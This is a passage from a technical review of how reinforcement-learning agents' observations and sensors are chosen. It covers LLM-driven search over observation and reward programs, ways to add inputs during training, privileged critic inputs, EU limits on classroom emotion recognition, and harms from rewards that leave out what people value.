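4. Three agents with different random seeds train from scratch. Their average success rate is the candidate's score.
5. LIMEN stores the candidate in an archive and picks a stored candidate to revise.
6. The model receives that candidate's code and success rate, along with the best programs so far, some structurally different ones, and recent failures with their error messages. It writes a new version, which goes back to step 2.

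Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes all 30 candidates in each search. Its instructions depend on the success rate of the candidate it is revising. At 0%, it is told to redesign the candidate, and above 90%, to simplify it and make it more robust.

The archive is a grid whose axes are the number of inputs the agent receives, up to 512, and the complexity of the reward program. Each candidate competes only with others in its cell, so a mediocre design with 10 inputs can stay in the archive alongside a better one with 200 and may later lead to a good design. LIMEN usually picks from the whole archive, favouring high scores, but 30% of the time it picks from one of several subgroups, with each member equally likely. A finished archive typically has 15 to 20 occupied cells, so LIMEN discards at most half of the 30 candidates.

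### What people still supply

A person still writes the task description, documents the state variables, chooses the learning algorithm and defines success. In one task, a four-legged robot succeeds if it stays up and drifts less than 10 cm on average. If its owner also wants it to be quiet, LIMEN will not optimize for that unless someone includes the robot's noise level in the success measure.

LIMEN also needs access to the simulator's state, which can include information that a real agent would lack. The four-legged robot's final observation mapping includes the force of each push. In another task, a robot arm follows a moving target, and its mapping uses the formula for the target's path to calculate where the target will be up to 1.6 seconds later. Outside the simulator, the four-legged robot would need a way to measure pushes, and the arm would need to know the target's path in advance.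 Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. LIMEN can help identify quantities worth measuring, but the designer still has to find sensors for them.

### Results on five tasks

Jaswal and colleagues tested LIMEN on three grid worlds and two simulated robots. They averaged the search scores below over three training seeds, then retrained agents on each winning design with ten seeds.

| Task | What counts as success | Inputs | Search score | After retraining |
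|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy grid | Pick up a blue pyramid within 80 steps | 174 | 99% | 99% |
| Medium grid | Place a yellow pyramid next to a green square within 80 steps | 102 | 97% | 99% |
| Hard grid | Cross four rooms, pick up an object that changes form, and place it next to a hexagon within 400 steps | 147 | 76% | 85% |
| Robot arm | Stay within 2 cm of a moving target on average for 500 steps | 94 | 67% | 45% |
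| Four-legged robot | Stay up for 500 steps despite pushes, drifting less than 10 cm on average | 98 | 55% | 48% |

The retrained figures are more reliable. A search keeps the highest of up to 30 noisy scores, so luck has probably inflated the winning score. Both robots did worse when retrained for the same number of steps. The medium and hard grid agents did better, but they also trained for longer.

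In a separate test with five seeds, the same designs reached success rates of 53.9% on the arm and 50.3% on the four-legged robot. Jaswal and colleagues then made the tasks harder and retrained the agents. Doubling the force of the pushes cut the four-legged robot's success to 17.8%, and more frequent pushes cut it to 10.3%. A faster target lowered the arm's success to 45.1%, and a wider path lowered it to 29.9%. They didn't search again for designs suited to the harder conditions, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from unsuitable inputs and how much from the extra difficulty.

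The paper gives two sets of figures for the language-model fees and computing time of a search. The main text estimates $3–11 in fees, with 1–3 hours of computing for a grid task and 6–7 for a robot. An itemised table in the appendix gives $1.94–5.61 in fees, with about 0.4–1.1 hours for a grid task and 3.6–5.6 for a robot. According to the appendix, fifteen searches cost $42.10 in total and took 36 hours on one graphics processor. These totals cover the five main searches and ten that revised only one of the two programs, but not the retraining.

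These low costs depend on a fast simulator. Training three agents on each of 30 arm designs takes up to 1.35 billion simulated steps. A tutoring program could not collect that much experience from real students.

### Poor observations and poor rewards

To find out which program mattered more, Jaswal and colleagues ran searches that changed only the observations or only the reward. In the medium grid, observation-only search reached 99% success. Reward-only search did far worse there, although its reward gave bonuses for each stage of the task. The paper gives two success rates for reward-only search in each grid, 19% and 2% in the medium grid and 1% and 4% in the hard grid. It doesn't explain the differences, but the search clearly failed in both grids by either figure.

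The default grid observation is a 7×7 view around the agent, with no explicit information about how objects relate. The program that LIMEN found for the medium grid does much of the planning for the agent by giving it the positions of both objects, the distances between them, the current stage of the task and the nearest free cell beside the square.

Jaswal and colleagues conclude that the default observations lacked structure. Those observations also left out information, because a 7×7 view covers at most 49 cells, while the medium grid has 81 and the hard grid has 169. LIMEN's programs scan the whole grid, so they reveal objects the agent couldn't otherwise see. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better-organised information from the benefit of more information. A designer may need only new code to reorganise the information, but may need a new sensor to add to it.

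The arm had the opposite problem. Its raw state already contained the positions it needed, but the original reward was given only for complete success. An untrained arm almost never keeps its average distance from the target within 2 cm, so it can't learn from the reward which movements are better. Observation-only search therefore scored 0%, while reward-only search reached about 70%.

The reward from the joint search shows how a better signal can help. Its main term depends on the distance d to the target, in metres:

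0.6 exp(−½(d/0.02)²) + 0.3 exp(−½(d/0.05)²) + 0.1 exp(−½(d/0.15)²)

The reward is about 0.01 at 30 cm from the target, 0.12 at 10 cm, 0.74 at 2 cm and 1 at the target. It increases as the arm gets closer, even when the arm is far from succeeding.

On the four-legged robot, one revision raised the success rate from 32% to 55%. The revision removed a condition in an earlier reward that gave the robot credit for its position only when it was upright. It also added inputs, so the gain can't be attributed to the reward change alone.

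### How reliable the search is

Jaswal and colleagues repeated the grid searches with five random seeds. Every search reached at least 97% on the easy grid and 87% on the medium one. On the hard grid, two reached 76% and 69%, while the other three stalled below 10%. The 85% in the table comes from retraining the top design from the best search, so it is weak evidence of how often LIMEN finds a good design.

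Repeating the search may be a practical way to deal with failures. If two in five searches succeed, a designer who runs three has a 78% chance of at least one success. This figure is uncertain because the success rate comes from only five searches.

To test whether feedback helped, Jaswal and colleagues also generated 30 independent candidates per task with the same model. These averaged 2.1% on the medium grid, 0.8% on the hard grid, 10.9% on the arm and 21.5% on the four-legged robot. The best of the 30 is a fairer comparison, since a search also keeps only its best candidate, but Jaswal and colleagues report that it too fell far short of LIMEN's result on all four tasks. The evidence is strong for the medium grid, where all five searches succeeded, but weaker for the hard grid, where most searches scored below 10% even with feedback.

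Searching for the observation and reward programs together wasn't always best. Observation-only search matched joint search on the easy and medium grids, and reward-only search beat joint search on the arm by 70% to 45%. (The paper's analysis attributes the arm result to observation-only search, but its figures show that it came from reward-only search.) Jaswal and colleagues suspect that complicated observations hurt the joint design's performance.

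Joint search could have kept the raw observations and matched the reward-only result, so it evidently failed to find a better design in its 30 attempts. Running the two simpler searches and keeping the better result would have matched or beaten joint search on these three tasks. The case for joint search is that neither simpler search works on every task, and a designer may not know in advance which program is at fault.

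The model also tends to supply too many inputs. The 174 inputs for the easy grid include 147 from three 7×7 maps, and the third map can be computed from the other two. LIMEN's score does not discourage extra inputs, and the archive reserves cells for large designs. Jaswal and colleagues suggest a penalty on the number of inputs.

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, use such a penalty in a related problem. Their agent is itself a language model, which normally rereads the whole history of its task before each action. A second model writes programs that replace this history with a short record, updated after every step:

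new record = φ(previous record, latest observation, last action)

The search looks for programs that maximise task success minus a penalty for the length of the agent's input, and rejects any that reduce success by more than a set fraction. On two collections of text-based tasks, the programs shortened the input by up to 71% on one and up to 57% on the other. Success changed by +1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3), so there was no clear loss.

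The agent in those tests stays fixed, so evaluating a program means running some episodes instead of training a new agent. A small neural network usually can't use a new set of inputs without further training. LIMEN could adopt the length penalty, but it would still have to train agents to evaluate its programs.

### Revision between runs and within a run

Several earlier systems also have a language model change what an agent observes. *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) introduced LESR, which adds computed features to the original state. *LERO* (Wei, Shan and Li, 2025) applied a similar cycle to teams of agents, and *Agent²* (Wei, Shan and colleagues, 2025) extended it to actions and the learning algorithm. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025) instead gave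 the agent suggested actions as an extra input.

| Method | What the model revises | When | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESR (July 2024) | Added features and an added reward | Between short training runs | Returns and the smoothness of each feature |
| LERO (March 2025) | Added observations and rewards for a team | Between runs, over four rounds | Task scores and the best earlier code |
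| Agent² (September 2025) | Observations, actions and rewards, then algorithm settings | Between runs, in up to 3 or 5 rounds per stage | Error messages and training metrics |
| Suggested actions (October 2025) | The value of one fixed input | Every 5 or 10 steps within a run | The current map, recent actions and the goal, but no training results |
| LIMEN (May 2026) | The whole observation mapping and the reward | Between runs, for 30 candidates | Success rates, returns and error messages |

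Only Jain and Grossmann's method changes anything during a training run, and it updates the value of an existing input rather than adding a new one. The other four can help a designer prepare a better agent, but they train a new agent on each version of the observation function, so they avoid having to carry a trained policy across a change of inputs.

### What the added observations contribute

LESR gives some of the clearest evidence that added features can help apart from any change in reward. It samples several pairs of feature and reward programs, trains an agent briefly on each pair, sends the results to the model and repeats. It then trains a new agent for longer on the best pair. In one simulated task, a robot arm pushes an object to a target. The results were:

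| What the agent received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original state and reward | 7% |
| Added features only | 78% |
| Added reward only | 6% |
| Both | 91% |

The features were essential on this task because the added reward didn't help without them. They contain no information beyond the original state, so they helped by making the state easier to use.

LESR improved average reward by 29% over five locomotion tasks, though a 93% gain on one task accounts for much of the average. With a single round of ten samples and no feedback, the average gain was only 3%. This agrees with LIMEN's result that the language model's first attempts are much less useful than its revisions.

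LESR's feedback includes a Lipschitz constant for each feature:

largest value of |change in reward| / |change in feature|, over pairs of recorded states

A low constant means that reward never changes sharply when the feature changes a little. Wang and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that smoother relationships make values easier to learn. But a feature can track reward smoothly without affecting which action is best, like the clock in the tutoring example. The constant also depends on units, so recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres divides it by 100 without adding any information. A trained agent's success is a better test of a feature, although it takes longer to measure.

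In LERO, revising the observations also helped more than revising the rewards. In one task, three agents spread out to cover three landmarks. With one of the learning algorithms, coverage was 24% without revisions, 32% when the model revised only the rewards, and 74.7% when it revised only the observations. Revising both also gave 74.7%. The observation-only and joint scores were identical in four of the five comparisons that report both, so the new rewards apparently added nothing in those cases.

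However, LERO's observation program receives what every agent on the team observes. It can therefore give one agent information that only its partner could see, which in practice would require the agents to communicate. Some of the improvement may come from this shared information. The reported scores are also inconsistent in places. For example, the same algorithm's score on a second task is 26% in the paper's text but 36% in its table.

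Agent² provides less evidence about observations because its first stage changes observations, actions and rewards together. That stage improved results in 83% of the combinations of task and algorithm. The largest gain was 55%, for a simulated four-legged "ant" whose reward rose from 3,854 to 5,981. But the published benchmark for the same task and algorithm is 4,823, and the gain over that would be only 24%.

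Changing several parts at once also risks a mismatch between the state, actions, reward and rules for ending an episode. The code can then run without errors and still give an agent a task it can't learn. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and Yi, 2026) describes ARPG, a system that designs these parts in sequence and checks them before training. The paper reports that this produces more successful policies than having a model design everything at once. LIMEN's checks mainly catch programs that crash or return invalid outputs, so it usually has to train an agent to discover a mismatch.

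### Suggested actions as an input

Jain and Grossmann's agent receives its normal observation, a suggested action and a flag that shows whether a suggestion is available. Every few steps, a language model reads the goal, the agent's recent actions and a text map of the grid, then suggests an action. The agent uses its rewards to learn when to follow the suggestions.

In a manual check of 30 suggestions, 73% matched the best action. On the hardest of three grid tasks, suggestions every five steps raised the final success rate from 17.2% to 29.5%, while suggestions every ten steps raised it only to 18.9%. Perfect suggestions from a planning program gave 42.1%, so better advice could help further. On the easiest task, agents ended at 100% with or without suggestions, but those with suggestions reached 50% nine times faster.

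The main drawback is the number of queries to the language model. A suggestion every five steps over five million steps of training requires about a million queries, compared with roughly 30 for a LIMEN search. The agent may also come to depend on the suggestions, and would then still need the language model after training.

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) avoids both problems by having a model write a complete advice policy before training. The policy computes its own features, such as whether a key is directly ahead, and uses them to choose actions. It supplies demonstrations and guides some of the agent's early exploration, but its influence fades as training continues. The method needs only a few queries to the model and never changes the agent's own inputs. It can therefore help an agent find good behaviour sooner, but it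 can't make up for a sensor the agent lacks.

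## Adding an input to an agent already in training

Suppose the tutoring program's designer agrees to add a webcam that detects frustration. The program already has a policy that it learned without the webcam. A standard neural network accepts a fixed number of inputs, so the designer can't simply connect the new reading. There are four main options:

| Method | What it preserves | Cost | Main risk |
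|---|---|---|---|
| Restart training | Nothing | A full training run | New experience may be scarce or expensive |
| Copy a table's values to both halves of a split | The old policy, exactly | Almost none | The agent may never try an action that has become the better one |
| Widen the network, with zero weights on the new input | The old policy, exactly | Some code, then further training | The agent may be slow to use the input |
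| Train a new network to imitate the old one | The old policy, approximately | An extra training run | The copy may fail in situations it did not practise |

### Copying a table's values

An agent that uses a table stores a separate value for each action after each observation. In the tutoring example, the program's estimates after a correct answer are 5 for a harder problem and 4 for encouragement. The designer copies both numbers to the "calm" and "frustrated" versions of that observation, so the program behaves as before until new results change the estimates.

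Suppose each result moves an estimate 10% of the way towards the reward received. Giving a frustrated student a harder problem earns 0, so after three results its estimate falls from 5 to 4.5, 4.05 and then 3.65, which is below encouragement's estimate of 4. But if the program averages all its results and the designer also copies a count of 1,000 past trials, it takes 251 such results for encouragement to look better. It is therefore better to copy the values and reset the counts.

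Copied values can also keep a program from discovering a better action. If a harder problem earned 4.5 with frustrated students, its copied estimate would start at 7.25 and fall to 4.5, which is still above the 4 copied for encouragement. A program that always took the action with the highest estimate would therefore never try encouragement with them, even though it earns 6.

### Giving the new input a weight of zero

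A unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. For example, a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ outputs 5 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. If the designer adds a third input with a weight of zero, the unit computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0x₃, so its output is still 5 whatever the value of x₃.

The new weight can still learn. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the error measure L changes with that weight. For the new weight, w₃, the gradient is

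∂L/∂w₃ = δ × x₃

where δ is the rate at which L changes with the unit's output. Suppose the output should have been 7 and L is half the squared error. Then δ = 5 − 7 = −2, and if x₃ = 1, the gradient is also −2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from 0 to 0.2. Over many examples, it keeps growing only if the unit's errors are related to x₃. Otherwise the updates tend to cancel out.

Adding a whole hidden unit takes more care. Suppose the new unit computes h = max(0, v × x₃) and passes the result on with weight u, so the output becomes 2x₁ − x₂ + uh. When the unit is active, the gradients are

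∂L/∂u = δ × h and ∂L/∂v = δ × u × x₃

If u and v both start at zero, h is zero too, so both gradients are zero and the unit can never learn. If v starts at 0.5 and u at zero, the output is still 5, but h is 0.5 and the gradient for u is −1. Once u is nonzero, v can learn too. New units also need starting weights that differ from each other, because identical units receive identical updates and never learn different functions.

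*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) widened image classifiers by copying hidden units and dividing each outgoing weight among the copies. For example, a unit with an outgoing weight of 6 becomes two units with weights of 3, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The widened networks learned faster than networks padded with random weights and reached the same accuracy as a network trained from scratch. Preserving behaviour matters even more in reinforcement learning, where a policy that suddenly gets worse also collects worse experience.

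Designers still start new inputs with zero weights. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, added 21 inputs describing a target leg movement to a simulated humanoid's original 253. The widened policy reproduced the old one's actions to within 0.00001. This single simulated run shows that the policy carried over to the wider input, but not how the result compares with restarting training. FERL similarly gives a new reward feature an initial weight of zero.

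### Imitating the old policy

Training a new network to imitate the old one lets the designer change the network's whole structure or remove inputs. Both networks receive the same situations, but only the new one receives the added input, and training adjusts it until its action probabilities match the old network's. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) mentions that OpenAI's project to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand used imitation for this purpose.

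The old policy never had the new reading, so copying it can't teach the new network how to use that reading. The network might still use the reading as a shortcut. If the old policy encouraged students after wrong answers, and those students were usually frustrated, the new network could learn to respond to frustration instead of the wrong answer. Its actions would match the old policy's in most of the training data, but not when a student was frustrated after a correct answer. The designer should therefore test the copy on unusual combinations of inputs before training it further.

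### How OpenAI Five's inputs changed

OpenAI Five, an agent that plays the team video game Dota 2, is an early, large-scale example of changing inputs during training. It trained from June 2018 to April 2019 and beat the world champions shortly before the end of the run. At each step, it received about 16,000 values describing the game.

Berner and colleagues modified the agent or its game about every two weeks, more than twenty times in total. Their published list groups the major changes under 15 dates, nine of which explicitly include new or revised observations, such as timers for when certain monsters would appear, line-of-sight information and the number of empty slots in a character's inventory. New items and game versions added more inputs. Some changes were tiny, such as the timing of a monster called Roshan, which added 16 parameters to a network of about 157 million.

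After adding an input, Berner and colleagues wanted the agent to act exactly as before in every game state s:

π_new(E_new(s)) = π_old(E_old(s))

"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes how OpenAI added inputs to an agent during training without initially changing how it played. OpenAI set the weights on the new inputs to zero, so the enlarged network started with the same outputs as the old one. When adding hidden units, it used random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. Neither technique worked for doubling the agent's memory, because the memory units feed back into one another, so OpenAI gave the new connections random weights small enough not to reduce the agent's skill noticeably.

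Besides preserving the policy, they had to rebuild the running record of past gradients that their training algorithm, Adam, uses to set the size of each weight's updates. The old record no longer fitted the altered network, so they kept the learning rate at zero for several hours after each change while Adam built up a new one. The agent played a fifth of its games against older versions of itself, so they had to convert all of those versions too. They kept some obsolete inputs and set them to constants, because removing them could have changed the agent's behaviour.

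"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes introducing new actions and game rules gradually where possible, starting with a small share of games and increasing it to 100%. When OpenAI's team once gave the agent control of an action all at once, the agent used it badly, adapted the rest of its strategy to those mistakes and lost skill overall. A designer could introduce an unreliable sensor the same way, by hiding its reading in most episodes at first.

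Berner and colleagues then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final inputs and game rules. After two months of training, using about 20% of the first run's computing, Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. This doesn't prove that the input changes held OpenAI Five back, because Rerun also had the final rules and network from the start and a simpler training schedule based on lessons from the first run.

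Restarting after each change would still have been a poor choice. Berner and colleagues estimate that twenty restarts would have taken 40 months instead of 10. If each restart had used as much computing as Rerun, the total would also have been about four times as high. The team also needed a skilled agent to test some inputs, because those inputs matter only to a skilled player. Their results favour modifying the existing agent while the inputs are still changing, then restarting once the inputs are final, if the designer has the resources.

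### Old data without the new reading

Rerun could play as many new games as it needed with every input available. A designer who installs a physical sensor usually has very little data that includes its readings, though plenty of older data from before it was installed.

Filling the gaps with zeros is risky because zero may be a real reading. If 0 means "calm", the data will show every past student as calm. A separate input that shows whether the reading is available removes this ambiguity.

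Clark, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensory Continual Learning*, added force sensing to a robot policy that had learned from 1,271 demonstrations of 21 tasks, using images but no force readings. They then trained it on a mixture of these demonstrations and 434 new ones, which covered five other tasks and included force readings. For the old demonstrations, which lacked force readings, they put a learned "missing" marker in place of the force input and didn't train the network to predict forces.

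They compared the result with a policy that had no force input and with one that had force input but trained only on the new demonstrations:

| Task | Force and earlier training | No force | No earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a vase | 11.5 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Insert a peg | 13 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Pick up and place an object | 7.5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Both the sensor and the earlier training appear to help when contact matters, though there were few trials. Clark and colleagues also report that the policy improved on all three earlier tasks they tested. Leaving the old demonstrations out of the second stage raised the policy's force-prediction error on earlier tasks from 8.4 to 12.4.

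*Beyond Sight* (2025) likewise reports that adding sensors to a pretrained robot policy worked far better than training the same network from scratch on a small multisensor dataset. Restarting was better for Dota 2, where new experience was plentiful, but both robot studies had little new data. Their policies were also trained to imitate demonstrations, so they didn't have to learn to use the new sensor by trial and error.

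A designer who has used VDR also has its guessed labels for the old data. Suppose the guesses are right 80% of the time for both kinds of student, and the mistakes are unrelated to the rewards. For students labelled "frustrated", the old records would then give average rewards of 2 for harder problems and 5.2 for encouragement, when the true values are 0 and 6. Encouragement still looks better, but its advantage shrinks from 6 to 3.2. VDR uses rewards to assign its labels, so its mistakes are probably more harmful than these. The designer can check the guesses by using VDR to label some new episodes and comparing those labels with the webcam's readings.

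### Scaling and settled habits

Giving a new input zero weight preserves behaviour only if adding it doesn't change the values that units receive from the old inputs. Some networks first subtract the average of all their inputs from each one. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the average is 2, so the example unit receives 1 and −1 and outputs 3. Adding x₃ = 8 raises the average to 4, so the unit receives −1 and −3 from its old inputs and outputs 1, even though x₃ has zero weight.

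The scale of the new input also affects learning. With simple gradient steps, recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres makes each change to the input's weight 100 times larger, and that change's effect on the output 10,000 times larger. The designer can avoid this by collecting some readings first and rescaling the input to match the others.

A well-trained policy may also try other actions too rarely to learn from the new input. Suppose the tutoring program sets frustrated students a harder problem with probability p, and encouraging them instead earns 6 more reward. The gradient pushing a typical network towards encouragement is 6p(1 − p). This is 1.5 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.06 when p is 0.99, because the program hardly ever tries encouragement. The designer can make the program explore more for a while after adding the webcam. Clark and colleagues also warn of the opposite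 problem, in which a policy relies too heavily on a new sensor.

Resuming training can change the task by accident. Bora's humanoid trained on harder terrain and faster walking as it improved, but the saved file didn't include those difficulty levels. At one restart, the top commanded speed fell from 1.7 to 1.0 metres per second and stayed there for 2,000 rounds of training. A fair comparison of the agent before and after an input change therefore requires testing both versions under the same conditions.

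Recent work still treats changing inputs as an open problem. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that new tasks may require new input features, and therefore changes to the network. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) covers new actions and rewards but leaves changes in the state space to other research.

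*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of computer models that track physical systems, suggests building models that accept a variable set of readings instead of a fixed list. It also warns that adding or removing sensors can weaken earlier evidence that a model is reliable. Even if an agent behaves exactly as before when it receives a new input, its behaviour may change as soon as training resumes, so the designer should repeat any safety tests that the old version passed.

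### Sensors used only during training

Some sensors are practical in a laboratory but too expensive or intrusive for everyday use. Volunteers might accept a webcam while the tutoring program is in development, but students at home might not. The program can still benefit from the webcam if it uses an actor-critic method, which trains two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates their value to help the actor learn. Only the actor is needed after training, so the critic can use extra inputs such as the webcam.

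Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that any extra signal that depends on the state can go to the critic without biasing the actor's training, provided the critic also receives the history of observations and actions. Averaged over the extra signal i, the critic's true values equal those without it:

E[Q(h, i, a) | h] = Q(h, a)

Here h is the history and a is the action. In the tutoring example, a critic with a webcam assigns a harder problem a value of 10 for calm students and 0 for frustrated ones. These average to 5, which is the value a critic without a webcam assigns.

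The webcam makes the actor's training less noisy. If the program always sets a harder problem, a critic without a webcam predicts 5 and is wrong by 5 every time, while a critic with one can predict every result exactly. But the finished program still has no input that shows who is frustrated, so it can average at most 5, not 8. A sensor used only in training can help an agent find the best policy its permanent inputs allow, but not a better one.

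An agent without the extra sensor can do worse by copying an expert who has it than by learning on its own. For example, an expert with a webcam sets harder problems for the calm half of students and encourages the rest. A program that copies the expert but can't detect students' moods can only choose between these actions at random, in the same proportions, which earns an average of 4.5. Ebi and colleagues avoid this problem because their actor learns from its own rewards, even if the critic has information about what the expert would do.

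They also offer two ways to choose signals for the critic. One tests for statistical dependence before training, and the other checks afterwards whether the signal improved value predictions. In their experiments, giving the critic carefully chosen signals worked as well as or better than giving it the full state.

### A physical test with flow measurements

Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, used real equipment to test the value of extra observations. Their agent rotated a cylinder in a small channel of flowing water to either increase or decrease the water's drag on it. The agent always received the measured drag, its previous command and the motor's actual speed. In half of the main runs, it also received a map of the flow behind the cylinder, which a laser and camera system measured in real time.

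They trained ten agents for each combination of goal and inputs, using a general-purpose algorithm called DreamerV3. Each agent had 60 one-minute episodes. The table shows the average change in drag over the last ten episodes, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Goal | With flow map | Without flow map |
|---|---|---|
| Increase drag | +25.5% ± 0.9 | +1.8% ± 4.3 |
| Decrease drag | −32.4% ± 1.6 | −31.4% ± 2.1 |

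With the flow map, agents took an average of 10 minutes to reach 80% of the drag increase that a good fixed rotation pattern achieves. Without it, none of the ten agents did so within the hour. For decreasing drag, the map mainly saved time. Agents reached the equivalent mark in 4.4 minutes with it and 9.0 minutes without it.

Terpin and D'Andrea attribute the difference to how the water responds. Drag fell at first in 94% of the episodes they analysed, and in 96% of the episodes that later achieved a sustained increase. An agent trying to increase drag is therefore usually penalised before it is rewarded, while an agent trying to decrease it is rewarded immediately. They don't claim to have proved that this is the only cause.

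The failure without flow data wasn't specific to one algorithm or network shape. Three other algorithms also failed to increase drag substantially without the flow map, even in one run that lasted ten hours. Filling the flow input with zeros instead of removing it made no clear difference.

The successful agents still used the flow map while they ran. To find out whether the agents' actions depended on it, Terpin and D'Andrea recorded the actions and replayed them as fixed sequences with no sensor feedback. Some replays increased drag by 23.2% and others decreased it by 32.1%, close to the original results. The researchers let the flow settle before each replay and didn't test how well the sequences coped with disturbances. They also didn't run the trained policies with the flow map switched off, so a designer can't assume those policies would work without it.

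These results suggest that a designer should value a sensor partly by how much it helps an agent learn. Without the map, no agent in the main experiment learned to increase drag substantially, even though good action sequences existed that needed no flow data. A designer who compared only the best possible behaviour with and without the map would have concluded that it was worth little.

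## Human judgement about which features should be used

A sensor can improve an agent's performance and still be wrong to install. The tutoring program's webcam would add 3 points of reward per decision, which an experiment could confirm, but the school would still have to judge whether that improvement justifies filming its students.

VDR's score measures only performance, because it depends entirely on the rewards the designer has specified. Keramati and Brunskill mention cost as a possible reason to start with few features, and readability as a benefit of a compact observation space, but neither affects the score. If an "I'm stuck" button and a camera in a student's bedroom identified frustration equally well, VDR would give the split the same score whichever one the designer had in mind. Price, privacy, fairness and readability count only if someone includes them in the reward or considers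 them separately.

### Weighing the gain against the cost

Price is the easiest of these to handle, with a simple rule:

net benefit = gain per decision × number of decisions − cost

The gain and the cost must be in the same units, so someone has to decide how much money a point of reward is worth. Suppose it is worth one cent, a webcam costs $20 per student, and the program makes 1,000 decisions for each student. A perfect frustration detector gains 3 points per decision, or $30 per student, which leaves $10 after the cost of the webcam. A detector that is right 80% of the time gains only 1.6 points per decision, or $16, so it loses $4. The perfect detector pays for itself after 667 decisions and the weaker one after 1,250. Decisions made while the program is still learning to use the webcam shouldn't count in full toward these totals.

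A designer who uses VDR should put its estimated gain, not its score, into this rule. That gain covers a whole episode, so the rule should use the number of episodes instead of the number of decisions.

The rule adds everyone's results together, which can hide unfairness. Suppose the detector is right 90% of the time for four-fifths of students but only 50% of the time for the rest, and the program always follows it. The first group averages 7.3 points per decision and the second 4.5, compared with 5 for both groups without the webcam. The overall average rises to about 6.7, so the webcam may pass the rule even though it leaves a fifth of the students worse off. The designer could switch it off for those students, but the program would need to know which students those are, and people may object to that input too.

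The loss of privacy is harder to quantify because it falls on the students, while the designer gets the benefit. The designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each minute of video, but can't work out from the program's experience how large that penalty should be. A fixed limit may suit such concerns better than a penalty. DRS treats readability this way, since the designer caps the number of concepts and the cap stays the same even if more concepts would increase reward.

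### The EU's ban on inferring students' emotions

In 2019, Keramati and Brunskill suggested a webcam and an emotion classifier, a combination that European Union law now rules out in most schools. Paragraph 1(f) of *Article 5* of the EU's AI Act bans the sale or use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The act's preamble, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, justifies the ban by citing the imbalance of power in work and education and the intrusiveness of the technology.

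The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under the act's bans.

The EU amended the act in July 2026 but left this ban in place. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the changes to Article 5 target AI-generated intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for these two new bans. An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, confirms that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

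A tutoring company therefore almost certainly cannot sell EU schools a program that detects frustration by webcam, nor can the schools use one, because choosing a better practice problem is neither a medical nor a safety purpose. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25* reports that the European Commission's guidelines give anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust as examples of emotions. Frustration is not among them, but the list is only illustrative, and the guidelines are not binding.

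Other ways of detecting frustration may be lawful. The amended act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can come from physical or behavioural characteristics, including facial images. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban is narrower than this definition. If that is right, a program that infers a student's mood only from correct and incorrect answers would fall outside the ban. Analysing typing rhythm instead of webcam images might not help, because typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic. The "I'm stuck" button avoids the problem because the student reports the difficulty and the program infers nothing.

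The act also affects using a webcam only during training. Its exemption for research, testing and development before a product reaches the market doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Volunteers in a laboratory could probably help train the program's critic, but a trial in ordinary classrooms would need another justification, such as the act's separate exemption for systems built and used solely for scientific research. Data protection law applies in either case.

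### When the reward omits something people value

A lawful and inexpensive sensor can still do harm if the reward is incomplete. Suppose the tutoring program's reward measures how long students keep working, and encouraging a frustrated student reduces learning by 8 points' worth that the reward doesn't count. Without the webcam, the program sets everyone a harder problem, which earns an average reward of 5 with no uncounted loss. With the webcam, it encourages frustrated students and earns an average reward of 8, but the true average is (10 + 6 − 8)/2 = 4. The webcam raises the measured average by 3 points but lowers the true average by 1, because it helps the program pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

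Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse how bad such omissions can become. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and would like to

maximise U(s), subject to C(s) ≤ 0

where s lists the level of every attribute, U is the person's utility, and C represents limited resources. More of any attribute raises utility but also uses resources. The person can't act directly and has to rely on a robot, whose objective can mention only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The robot keeps changing the world until it can't improve this incomplete objective, called the proxy, any further.

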